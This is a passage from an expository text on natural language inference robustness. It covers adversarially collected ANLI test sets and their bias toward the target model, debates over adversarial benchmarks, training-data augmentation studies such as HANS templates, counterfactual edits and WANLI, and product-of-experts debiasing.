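| BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI (opponent in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 (opponent in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
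| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 (opponent in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| XLNet-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% | 89.6% |

After training on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa labels over 90% of their pairs correctly but does worse than chance on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI. Part of this drop comes from how Nie and colleagues selected the test pairs.

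Suppose that writers produce 1,000 correctly labelled pairs and the opponent gets 100 of them wrong. Those 100 become the test. The opponent scores 0% on it, although it was right about 90% of what the writers produced. Any other model's score depends on how many of the opponent's errors it shares:

accuracy on the test = 1 − (shared errors / opponent's errors).

A second model also makes 100 errors, shares 80 of them with the first, and scores 20%. A third model makes 150 errors but shares only 60 with the first, so it scores 40% despite being the weakest of the three.

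BERT scores 0.0% in round 1 because every pair in that round had to fool it. In rounds 2 and 3, the opponents were groups of models, which score around 20% because each pair had to fool only one model in the group. The RoBERTa model trained on just SNLI and MNLI was never an opponent, but it started from the same pretrained weights as the later opponents and shares many of their errors. As a result, the ranking of BERT and RoBERTa depends on the round. With the same training data, RoBERTa is far ahead in round 1, but BERT is ahead by 3.5 points in round 2 and 6.7 points in round 3.

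Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model its writers set out to fool. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they fine-tuned 18 pretrained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. On round 1, about half the models were at chance and the stronger ones were well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most were at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large was well below chance. The pairs are therefore hard for models of this kind in general, but RoBERTa's score exaggerates the difficulty.

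Even these comparisons depend partly on the model that annotators tried to fool, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. In a later study of ANLI, the answers of RoBERTa and XLNet correlated at 0.64 with each other but only at 0.36 and 0.39 with the gold labels.

### What models learn from ANLI's training data

Training on FEVER and ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 22 to 26 points on each round. BERT gained 19 points on round 2 and 15 on round 3. Both models' SNLI and MNLI scores changed by less than one point. XLNet's gain is unknown because Nie and colleagues report no XLNet model trained without ANLI. Trained on the same data as RoBERTa, XLNet scored higher on rounds 2 and 3 but lower on round 1, SNLI and MNLI. RoBERTa's disadvantage from being the model people tried to fool in rounds 2 and 3 therefore seems to persist after training on ANLI.

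Training on ANLI improves RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI even when the training set stays the same size. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of a sample of SNLI and MNLI with the same number of ANLI pairs, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round 1 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3. Accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same.

However, most of the improvement on a round comes from training data written in that round. BERT's results show this most clearly, because the writers were not trying to fool BERT in rounds 2 and 3.

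| Added to SNLI and MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Training on more than 60,000 pairs from the first two rounds raised accuracy on round 3 by less than five points, and adding round 3's own training pairs raised it by another 13. Round 3 used new kinds of text, which may partly explain the difference.

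Models may also learn partly from clues in a round's hypotheses. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and compared it with the model trained on both premises and hypotheses.

| RoBERTa's training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
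| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Context and hypothesis | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The clues that models learn from SNLI and MNLI do not help on ANLI, as one would expect of pairs chosen to fool such models. But ANLI has its own clues, and a model that learned them scored 9 to 16 points above chance without seeing the context. On rounds 2 and 3, adding the context raised the score by less than three points.

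Nie and colleagues conclude that these two test sets are too hard for the models of the time, and that the training data are sound. They point out that RoBERTa scored 86.3% on MNLI after training on ANLI alone, which it could hardly have done by learning clues. This is a good argument for the training data, but it does not show that the gains on rounds 2 and 3 come from better inference, since a model could have made nearly all of them from the hypothesis alone.

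Models may also pick up the habits of individual writers. Some writers contributed only to the test sets. The three models trained on all the data scored 3 to 5 points lower on those writers' pairs than on the whole test, a difference that Nie and colleagues call negligible.

On the stress tests, adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Accuracy barely changed on the two tests that add a tautology, such as "and true is true", to the hypothesis, going from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and from 67.9% to 67.4% on word overlap. ANLI's writers were trying to fool a model with sensible sentences, so they probably had little reason to add tautologies.

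### Which kinds of inference fail

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela examined all 3,200 development pairs. One linguist spent several hundred hours marking the kinds of inference a person would need to reach each gold label. A pair could involve several. The last three columns give the average probability that models trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI assigned to the correct label.

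| Kind | Covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | RoBERTa | XLNet | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Outside facts, plausibility | 58% | 63% | 64% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Basic | Word meaning, negation, comparison | 31% | 41% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Numerical | Quantities, dates, ages | 41% | 39% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Tricky | Rearranged syntax, implied meaning, wordplay | 30% | 29% | 26% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
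| Reference | Pronouns, names, family relations | 25% | 29% | 28% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On average, ALBERT did worst on "tricky" inferences, while RoBERTa and XLNet did worst on reference. Williams, Thrush and Kiela nevertheless describe tricky inferences as the hardest for every model. The study's 2020 preprint, which tested weaker models, also ranked reference as hardest. Each model's averages for its easiest and hardest kinds of inference differ by eight points or less, so no single kind accounts for the failures.

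Four of the finer categories stayed difficult even though they are common in ANLI: outside facts, coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing), negation and rearranged syntax. In one pair that needs an outside fact, a news story reports that a biker hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary". The opponent model answered neutral, although lampposts do not move. In a coreference pair, a tutor called Tim cannot get through to a student, whom the story calls "him", and has to give up. The hypothesis is "Tim gave up on her eventually". The opponent model labelled it as entailment, but the gold label is contradiction.

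The percentages for each round are a poor guide to what the models had learned, because they also depend on where the text came from. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and round 3 drew on other sources too. Across the development sets, 40% of the pairs from Wikipedia need numerical inference, compared with 4% of those from fiction. The change in sources could help explain why numerical inferences became half as common in round 3, even if training on earlier rounds had not taught RoBERTa to handle numbers.

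The linguist disagreed with the gold label in only 2% to 3% of pairs. Other labels depend on a debatable convention. In one story, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The model predicted entailment, which is logically correct because giving all of something includes giving some of it. The gold label is contradiction, because in conversation "some" usually suggests "not all". Another label is out of date. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old" was an entailment in 2019, because films with that title came out in 1978 and 2004.

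### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can rank first by making different errors from the original model, even if it makes just as many. A developer could aim for this by pretraining on text that the original model never saw. The selection can also remove pairs that test skills the original model already has, so a later model could lack those skills and still do well.

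Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, adds that even the absolute score means little, because people make mistakes too, and writers could in principle assemble a test on which a particular person scores 0%. He also warns that the procedure can bias debatable labels against the opposing model's answer, as may have happened with the pair about Greg. He still recommends the method for collecting training data and for finding a model's weaknesses.

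Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary benchmarks. They want test sets that cover the full range of language in a domain, have carefully checked labels and are large enough to detect small differences between models. They also want separate tests for harmful social biases.

Several of ANLI's creators answered such objections in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a website for collecting data in this way. Kiela and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the average case, whereas a system in critical use must also cope with the worst case. Ordinary tests also contain clues to the label, and models soon reach the top scores on them. An adversarial test can continue with a new round whenever models master the last one. An ANLI pair cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, but Kiela and colleagues think the extra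 expense could pay off if the test stays useful for longer.

ANLI's developers acknowledge that the model people try to fool can influence the data too strongly, and that examples written to fool it may be unnatural. They therefore began a fourth round with two target models of different designs, and they recommend testing models on every round and on good non-adversarial tests. Using several target models should reduce the bias, although a model similar to any of them would still be at a disadvantage.

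The reversal between BERT and RoBERTa supports Bowman and Dahl's objection to using ANLI to rank models. The results from Phang and colleagues give some support for using it, since the strongest models in that study, which the annotators had not been trying to fool, also did best on rounds 2 and 3. ANLI scores therefore partly reflect ability, but small differences between models are hard to interpret.

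The verified error rates avoid much of the problem because they count errors among all the hypotheses people wrote, not just those that fooled the model. Bowman and Dahl favour occasional competitions that compare several systems by how hard it is to write valid examples that fool each one. ANLI's rates don't quite provide that comparison, because the contexts changed between rounds and writers had more tries after the first round.

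## Changing the training examples

BERT succeeded on HANS after extra training on similar pairs, which suggested that its original failure came from MNLI's training pairs rather than the model's design. Researchers can test this further by changing the training pairs while keeping the design and pretraining the same. Training on ANLI is one way to do this, but its pairs differ from MNLI's in many ways. Several other experiments instead add pairs of a single known kind.

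### Adding pairs built like HANS

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from the 30 HANS templates, none of them identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to MNLI. This enlarged the training set by about 8%. The table shows how their four models then scored on the pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. When trained on MNLI alone, none of the four had scored above 16% on any of the three kinds of pair.

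| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

DAM's 26% is due to its design, which ignores word order. It represents "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" identically, whatever the training data contain. ESIM and BERT did not have this limit, but they lacked the necessary training data.

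HANS is unusually easy to learn from training examples, because a program generated its sentences from a small number of templates. Tu and colleagues compared it with PAWS, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, in which swapped words often change the meaning. They trained models on up to 11,990 examples from each. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

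A model could also score 100% by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six templates out of the added pairs and tested the model on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | MNLI only | With other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
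| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | Not entailed | 1% | 93% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | Not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
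| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

When McCoy and colleagues left either kind of passive out of the added training pairs, BERT replaced one shortcut with another. Without the entailed passives, the added pairs still included passives that were not entailments, and BERT apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". Without the non-entailed passives, the remaining passives were all entailments, and BERT wrongly labelled every test pair as entailed.

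When BERT was tested on each template with that template left out of the added data, its average accuracy over all 30 templates rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed pairs but fell from 98% to 73% on entailed pairs. The sum of the two accuracies rose from 110% to 128%, where 100% is chance level and 200% is perfect, so BERT made about a fifth of the possible improvement on templates it had not seen. These are single training runs, and another random seed could give a somewhat different result.

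The added pairs also helped on Dasgupta and colleagues' test of comparisons ("The woman is more cheerful than the man"), which uses a different vocabulary and construction. On short pairs that were not entailments, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73%. On long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain did not come from answering "entailment" less often in general.

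### A few hundred swapped sentences

Thirty thousand pairs might have taught BERT new grammar, or only led it to use grammar it had already learned. Min, McCoy and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. Their *missed connection hypothesis* is that BERT extracts sentence structure but does not use it for inference, because so few MNLI pairs require it. If so, a few pairs with one construction should be enough to make BERT use sentence structure, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. Their *representational inadequacy hypothesis* is that pretraining did not give BERT the necessary structure. If so, BERT would need many examples of each construction, and training on one would do little for the others.

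They found MNLI sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and wrote a program to alter them. In the most successful version, the program took a hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", used it as a new premise, and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled each of these pairs "neutral". They then added 101, 405 (about 0.1% of MNLI's training set) or 1,215 pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each number.

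The 100 comparison copies of BERT, trained on MNLI alone, averaged 19% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. With 101 added pairs the average was 53%, and with 405 or 1,215 it was 100%. The next table shows results with 1,215 added pairs on constructions that those pairs did not contain.

| HANS pairs | Not entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after | Sum, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
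| Overlap: prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 141% → 175% |
| Overlap: relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 132% → 172% |
| Overlap: "and" | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 128% → 147% |
| Overlap: passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 101% → 80% |
| Subsequence: all kinds | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 104% → 108% |
| Constituent: all kinds | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 112% → 115% |

The first three rows support the missed connection hypothesis. A few hundred swapped sentences could hardly have taught BERT how prepositional phrases and relative clauses work, so it must have learned much of this already. Min and colleagues also report a smaller but significant improvement on subsequence pairs. Judging by the sums, most of that improvement probably came from a general shift towards answering "not entailed".

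On passives, the model became worse than one that could not tell the two kinds apart. Min and colleagues think representational inadequacy may hold for passives, and that BERT would need many more examples of them. This fits the earlier experiment, in which BERT mastered passives after training on about 2,000 of them. Adding passive sentences instead of swapped ones barely helped, even on passives, possibly because the model could rely on the word "by" as a simpler cue.

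The swapped sentences were often odd. For example, "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels were also doubtful, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller very probably met the buyer. Accuracy on MNLI nevertheless stayed at 84%. In a control experiment, adding pairs with randomly ordered words and random labels did not reliably change accuracy on HANS. The benefit therefore depended on pairs in which word order decided the label.

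### The counterexamples already in MNLI

MNLI contains a small number of such pairs, and Tu and colleagues argue that larger pretrained models do better on HANS because they learn more from these pairs. They fine-tuned five models for up to 20 passes through MNLI, much longer than usual, and averaged the results of five runs of each.

| Model | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
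| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues then sorted MNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and deleted them starting with the highest overlap. The more they deleted, the worse every model did on HANS. Deleting the same number of random pairs had no such effect. After a 6.4% cut, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. That cut removed far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so the models must also have been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

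This is strong evidence that pretraining alone does not overcome the shortcut. Pretraining lets a model generalise from a few exceptions to the shortcut, but this advantage mostly disappears when the training data contains no exceptions.

The account also fits the uneven results on HANS. Of the 727 exceptions, 85% belong to the general overlap type, which leaves about 110 for subsequences and constituents together. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on HANS's overlap pairs, 63.9% on subsequences and 70.0% on constituents, and RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The two narrower types may also be harder.

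Models learn the exceptions slowly. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. On the training pairs with at least 80% overlap that are not entailments, the loss took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off will stop too early for the model to learn these pairs well.

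Training on related datasets can help a model learn from the exceptions in its main dataset. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI together with SNLI and two paraphrase datasets, its HANS score rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa-base did not improve. In a similar experiment on paraphrases, deleting the exceptions from the main dataset removed most of the benefit of the extra data, while deleting those in the extra data made little difference.

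However, the labelled pairs may not be the whole explanation. In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) used SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. A simple model that used only word overlap scored 65% on MNLI but 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing. Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong ending in each SWAG question with a near copy of the premise. For example, after "Someone holds up a key", the new ending was "a key holds up someone". Models fine-tuned on SWAG chose these endings so often that they scored below chance.

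A model can favour overlapping text even when overlap does not predict the correct answer in its labelled training data. SWAG's training questions probably contained few wrong endings with high overlap, so the model had little training in rejecting them. Removing a correlation from the training data is therefore not always enough, and a model may need examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

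### Editing SNLI pairs to change their labels

Templates and swaps require researchers to know the shortcut in advance. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried a more general method. They asked crowd workers to edit one sentence of an SNLI pair just enough to change the pair's label. Anything the workers leave unchanged then appears with more than one label, so in principle it no longer predicts the label.

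Each original pair gave rise to four new ones. Workers edited the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and then did the same with the premise. Two edits of a hypothesis show the method:

- The premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it.
- "The man wears glasses" is an entailment.
- "The man wears bifocals" is neutral.

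One worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair". This changed the label for the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" from entailment to neutral.

Three other workers checked each new pair. The final training set had about 1,670 original pairs and 6,660 edited ones. Within each group of five pairs, three share a hypothesis but have different labels, which should make the hypothesis alone much less informative. A network trained only on these hypotheses scored 44.0% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary hypotheses.

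Kaushik and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on complete pairs.

| Training pairs | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,670 ordinary and 6,660 edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The 20-point gain on edited premises is large, and training on even 500,000 ordinary pairs did not match it. As in Srikanth and Rudinger's test, a model that ignored the premise would get the edited test pairs wrong. But these pairs came from the same editing process as the edited training pairs, so the gain may not carry over to other data.

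Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa-base on the counterfactually augmented set, on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size, and on the 1,670 or so original pairs alone, then tested it on MNLI. Training on the augmented set gave better results than training on the original pairs alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Results on most of the stress tests were similar. On HANS, performance stayed below 3% with every training set.

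On one stress test, which adds "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis, models trained on the edited set did worse even than models trained on the original pairs alone, which had a fifth as much data. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. The word lists from Kaushik and colleagues are consistent with this, since "no" is among the words that workers most often inserted when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

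The edited set is also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Editing is not obviously cheaper than writing new pairs. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision, and workers took about four minutes per revised sentence. Huang and colleagues see no reason to collect training data by editing under the current procedure if writing a new pair takes no longer.

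### Why narrow edits can fail to help

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these results with an example. The premise "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" entails the hypothesis "the two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Every other word now occurs once with each label, so a model that counts words will learn to use only the verb. It will then fail on "The three children near the lady are eating something", where the number makes the hypothesis false.

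In a simple numerical example of the general problem, the label and each clue have the value +1 or −1. The verb, the number word and one irrelevant clue all agree with the label in the original data, and the worker changes only the verb.

| | Label | Verb | Number word | Irrelevant clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited pair | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of label × clue | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

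The edit removes the link between the label and the irrelevant clue, as intended, but it also removes the link between the label and the number word, which is valid evidence. The model cannot distinguish the two. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that if edits change only a small enough part of the valid evidence, training on them can give worse results than training without them.

They tested the idea on the edited SNLI pairs, sorted by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 pairs with one type of edit, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs made with each type of edit, averaged over five seeds.

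| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

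Training on replaced words or on insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit and mostly lowered it on the others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between seeds, which reached five points. Training on phrase replacement did better on all types of edit, probably because phrase replacement includes many different changes. When Joshi and He kept the number of pairs fixed and mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

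They also found that the crowdsourced edits worsened SNLI's word-overlap and negation biases, which supports the suspicion of Huang and colleagues. Workers have habits when they edit sentences in a hurry, as they do when they write them.

Larger edits might avoid some of these problems. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely and found that the rewrites could be better training data than people's minimal edits. The task was sentiment classification, so the result may not hold for NLI.

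### WANLI: new pairs from a language model

If training examples need variety, a language model may provide more of it than workers who write hundreds of hypotheses. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write new pairs modelled on difficult ones in MNLI, and had people check them.

To find difficult pairs, they used *dataset cartography*, a method that tracks a model's answers during training. *Easy-to-learn* pairs are those the model gets right throughout, and *hard-to-learn* pairs are those it keeps getting wrong. On *ambiguous* pairs, the model's probability for the correct label goes up and down. If that probability is 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 after five passes through the data, its standard deviation is 0.26. For an easy-to-learn pair with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, it is about 0.01. Earlier work had found that training on ambiguous pairs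 makes models more robust. These pairs may include many exceptions to shortcuts, since models take longer to learn such exceptions.

The procedure had four steps.

1. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and took the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs, leaving out telephone conversations. For each one, they found the four pairs with the same label that the model represented most similarly.
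2. They gave each group of five to GPT-3 and had it write up to five more pairs of the same kind, which produced 372,404 pairs.
3. A program removed copies and other obvious failures and kept the half of the remainder on which RoBERTa had been least settled. These pairs had no labels yet, so the program measured the standard deviation for all three labels and used the largest.
4. Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. They chose a label, and could revise the text or discard the pair.

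In one MNLI pair from the first step, the premise is that each part has a 5 percent probability of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

WANLI has 107,885 pairs, and workers revised only 3.5% of them. Liu and colleagues accepted a revision only when both workers had made one, because workers with more freedom tended to simplify the pairs and bring back the familiar artifacts.

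The table compares RoBERTa-large after training on MNLI, WANLI, or both. FEVER is the fact-checking data that ANLI's developers also used, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. The diagnostic set is GLUE's collection of expert-written pairs.

| Test | MNLI (393,000 pairs) | WANLI (103,000 pairs) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE diagnostic set | 68.5% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| HANS | 78.1% | 89.3% | 82.0% |
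| ANLI | 32.4% | 41.1% | 36.8% |
| FEVER | 68.3% | 70.1% | 70.8% |
| QNLI | 52.7% | 81.4% | 68.4% |
| MNLI matched (development set) | 90.3% | 80.2% | 89.9% |

Training on WANLI beat training on MNLI on three further tests. The size of the gain on QNLI is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 76.8% for WANLI, which is still far above MNLI's score. T5-base, which was not used to choose the pairs, improved by similar amounts on the diagnostic set, HANS and ANLI.

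The new pairs must have contributed to the gains, beyond the effect of choosing ambiguous examples. RoBERTa scored only 74.9% on HANS after training on the 103,000 most ambiguous MNLI pairs, less than after training on all of MNLI. When Liu and colleagues added two other sets of machine-made pairs to MNLI, the HANS score rose much less, to 79.0% with one set and 80.5% with the other.

Part of WANLI's advantage on HANS may come from its labelling instructions. Under these rules, "if X, then Y" establishes neither X nor Y, and a claim is not true just because someone says it. HANS tests both points, and MNLI's workers did not have these rules.

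The main drawback is the ten-point drop on MNLI. Some of that drop may be harmless, if it reflects artifacts and conventions of MNLI that models do not learn from WANLI, but some may reflect kinds of text that WANLI lacks, such as telephone conversations. Training on both corpora keeps nearly all of the MNLI accuracy but loses about two thirds of the gain on HANS and nearly half the gain on QNLI.

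WANLI cost about $0.27 per finished pair, compared with Kiela and colleagues' figure of $0.64 for MNLI. The WANLI figure covers two reviews of each pair, at $0.12 per review, and a total of $678 for GPT-3, but not pilot studies or fees.

WANLI has its own artifacts. After Liu and colleagues balanced the labels and matched the sizes of the corpora, a simple classifier could correctly label 41.6% of WANLI's pairs from the hypothesis alone, compared with 49.6% for MNLI. It could also label 42.9% of WANLI's pairs from the premise alone, whereas MNLI's premises don't help predict the label because each one appears with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" predict labels in WANLI for no obvious reason. GPT-3 also had trouble writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the corpus. Of the places that WANLI mentions, 46% are in the United States, compared with 26% in MNLI.

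## Discounting examples that a shortcut can solve

Adding or rewriting training pairs gives a model more examples in which a shortcut fails. Another approach keeps the training pairs as they are and changes how much the model learns from each one. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed nearly the same three-step method at about the same time.

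1. Train a weak model that sees only the suspected shortcut, for example the hypothesis alone or a few measures of word overlap.
2. Freeze the weak model and train the main model on complete pairs, computing the loss from both models' probabilities multiplied together.
3. Discard the weak model and use the main model alone on new pairs.

If *p*ₖ is the main model's probability for label *k* and *b*ₖ is the weak model's, the combined probability is

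*c*ₖ = *p*ₖ*b*ₖ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ,

and the loss is −log *c*(gold label). This combination is called a *product of experts*.

### How the product changes what a model learns

Suppose the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each. The last column shows 1 minus the combined probability of the right label, which is how strongly training raises the main model's score for that label.

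| Weak model's probabilities (right label first) | Combined probability of the right label | Loss | Push on the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weak model | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.36/0.39 = 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.02/0.305 = 0.07 | 2.72 | 0.93 |

The main model learns about an eighth as much as usual from the pair that the shortcut solves, and about one and a half times as much from the pair that the shortcut gets wrong. He and colleagues show that the main model learns nothing from an example when the weak model is certain and right. When the weak model gives all three labels the same probability, the main model trains as usual.

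The product also removes the training benefit of learning the shortcut. In the earlier example, 60% of the hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, 20% are neutral and 20% are entailments. If the weak model already predicts these proportions, the combined probabilities are correct when the main model gives the three labels equal probability, so the main model has nothing to learn from the word alone.

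This reasoning assumes that, among pairs with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the other evidence. Clark and colleagues built an artificial version of MNLI that breaks this assumption. A token at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the label, and a token at the end showed whether the first token was reliable or random. When the first token was random, the main model should have given the indicated label a probability of about 33%, but it gave 22.5%. It had learned to cancel out the weak model's predictable mistakes and kept doing so after the weak model was removed.

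### Gains on HANS and losses on MNLI

For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a weak model with five features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They compared the product with two alternatives. In one, the main model learns how much weight to give the weak model's prediction for each pair. The other, *example reweighting*, multiplies a pair's ordinary loss by 1 − *b*(gold label), so the two pairs in the worked example would get weights of 0.10 and 0.95. The scores are for BERT-base.

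| Training method | HANS | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product with learned trust | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Example reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |

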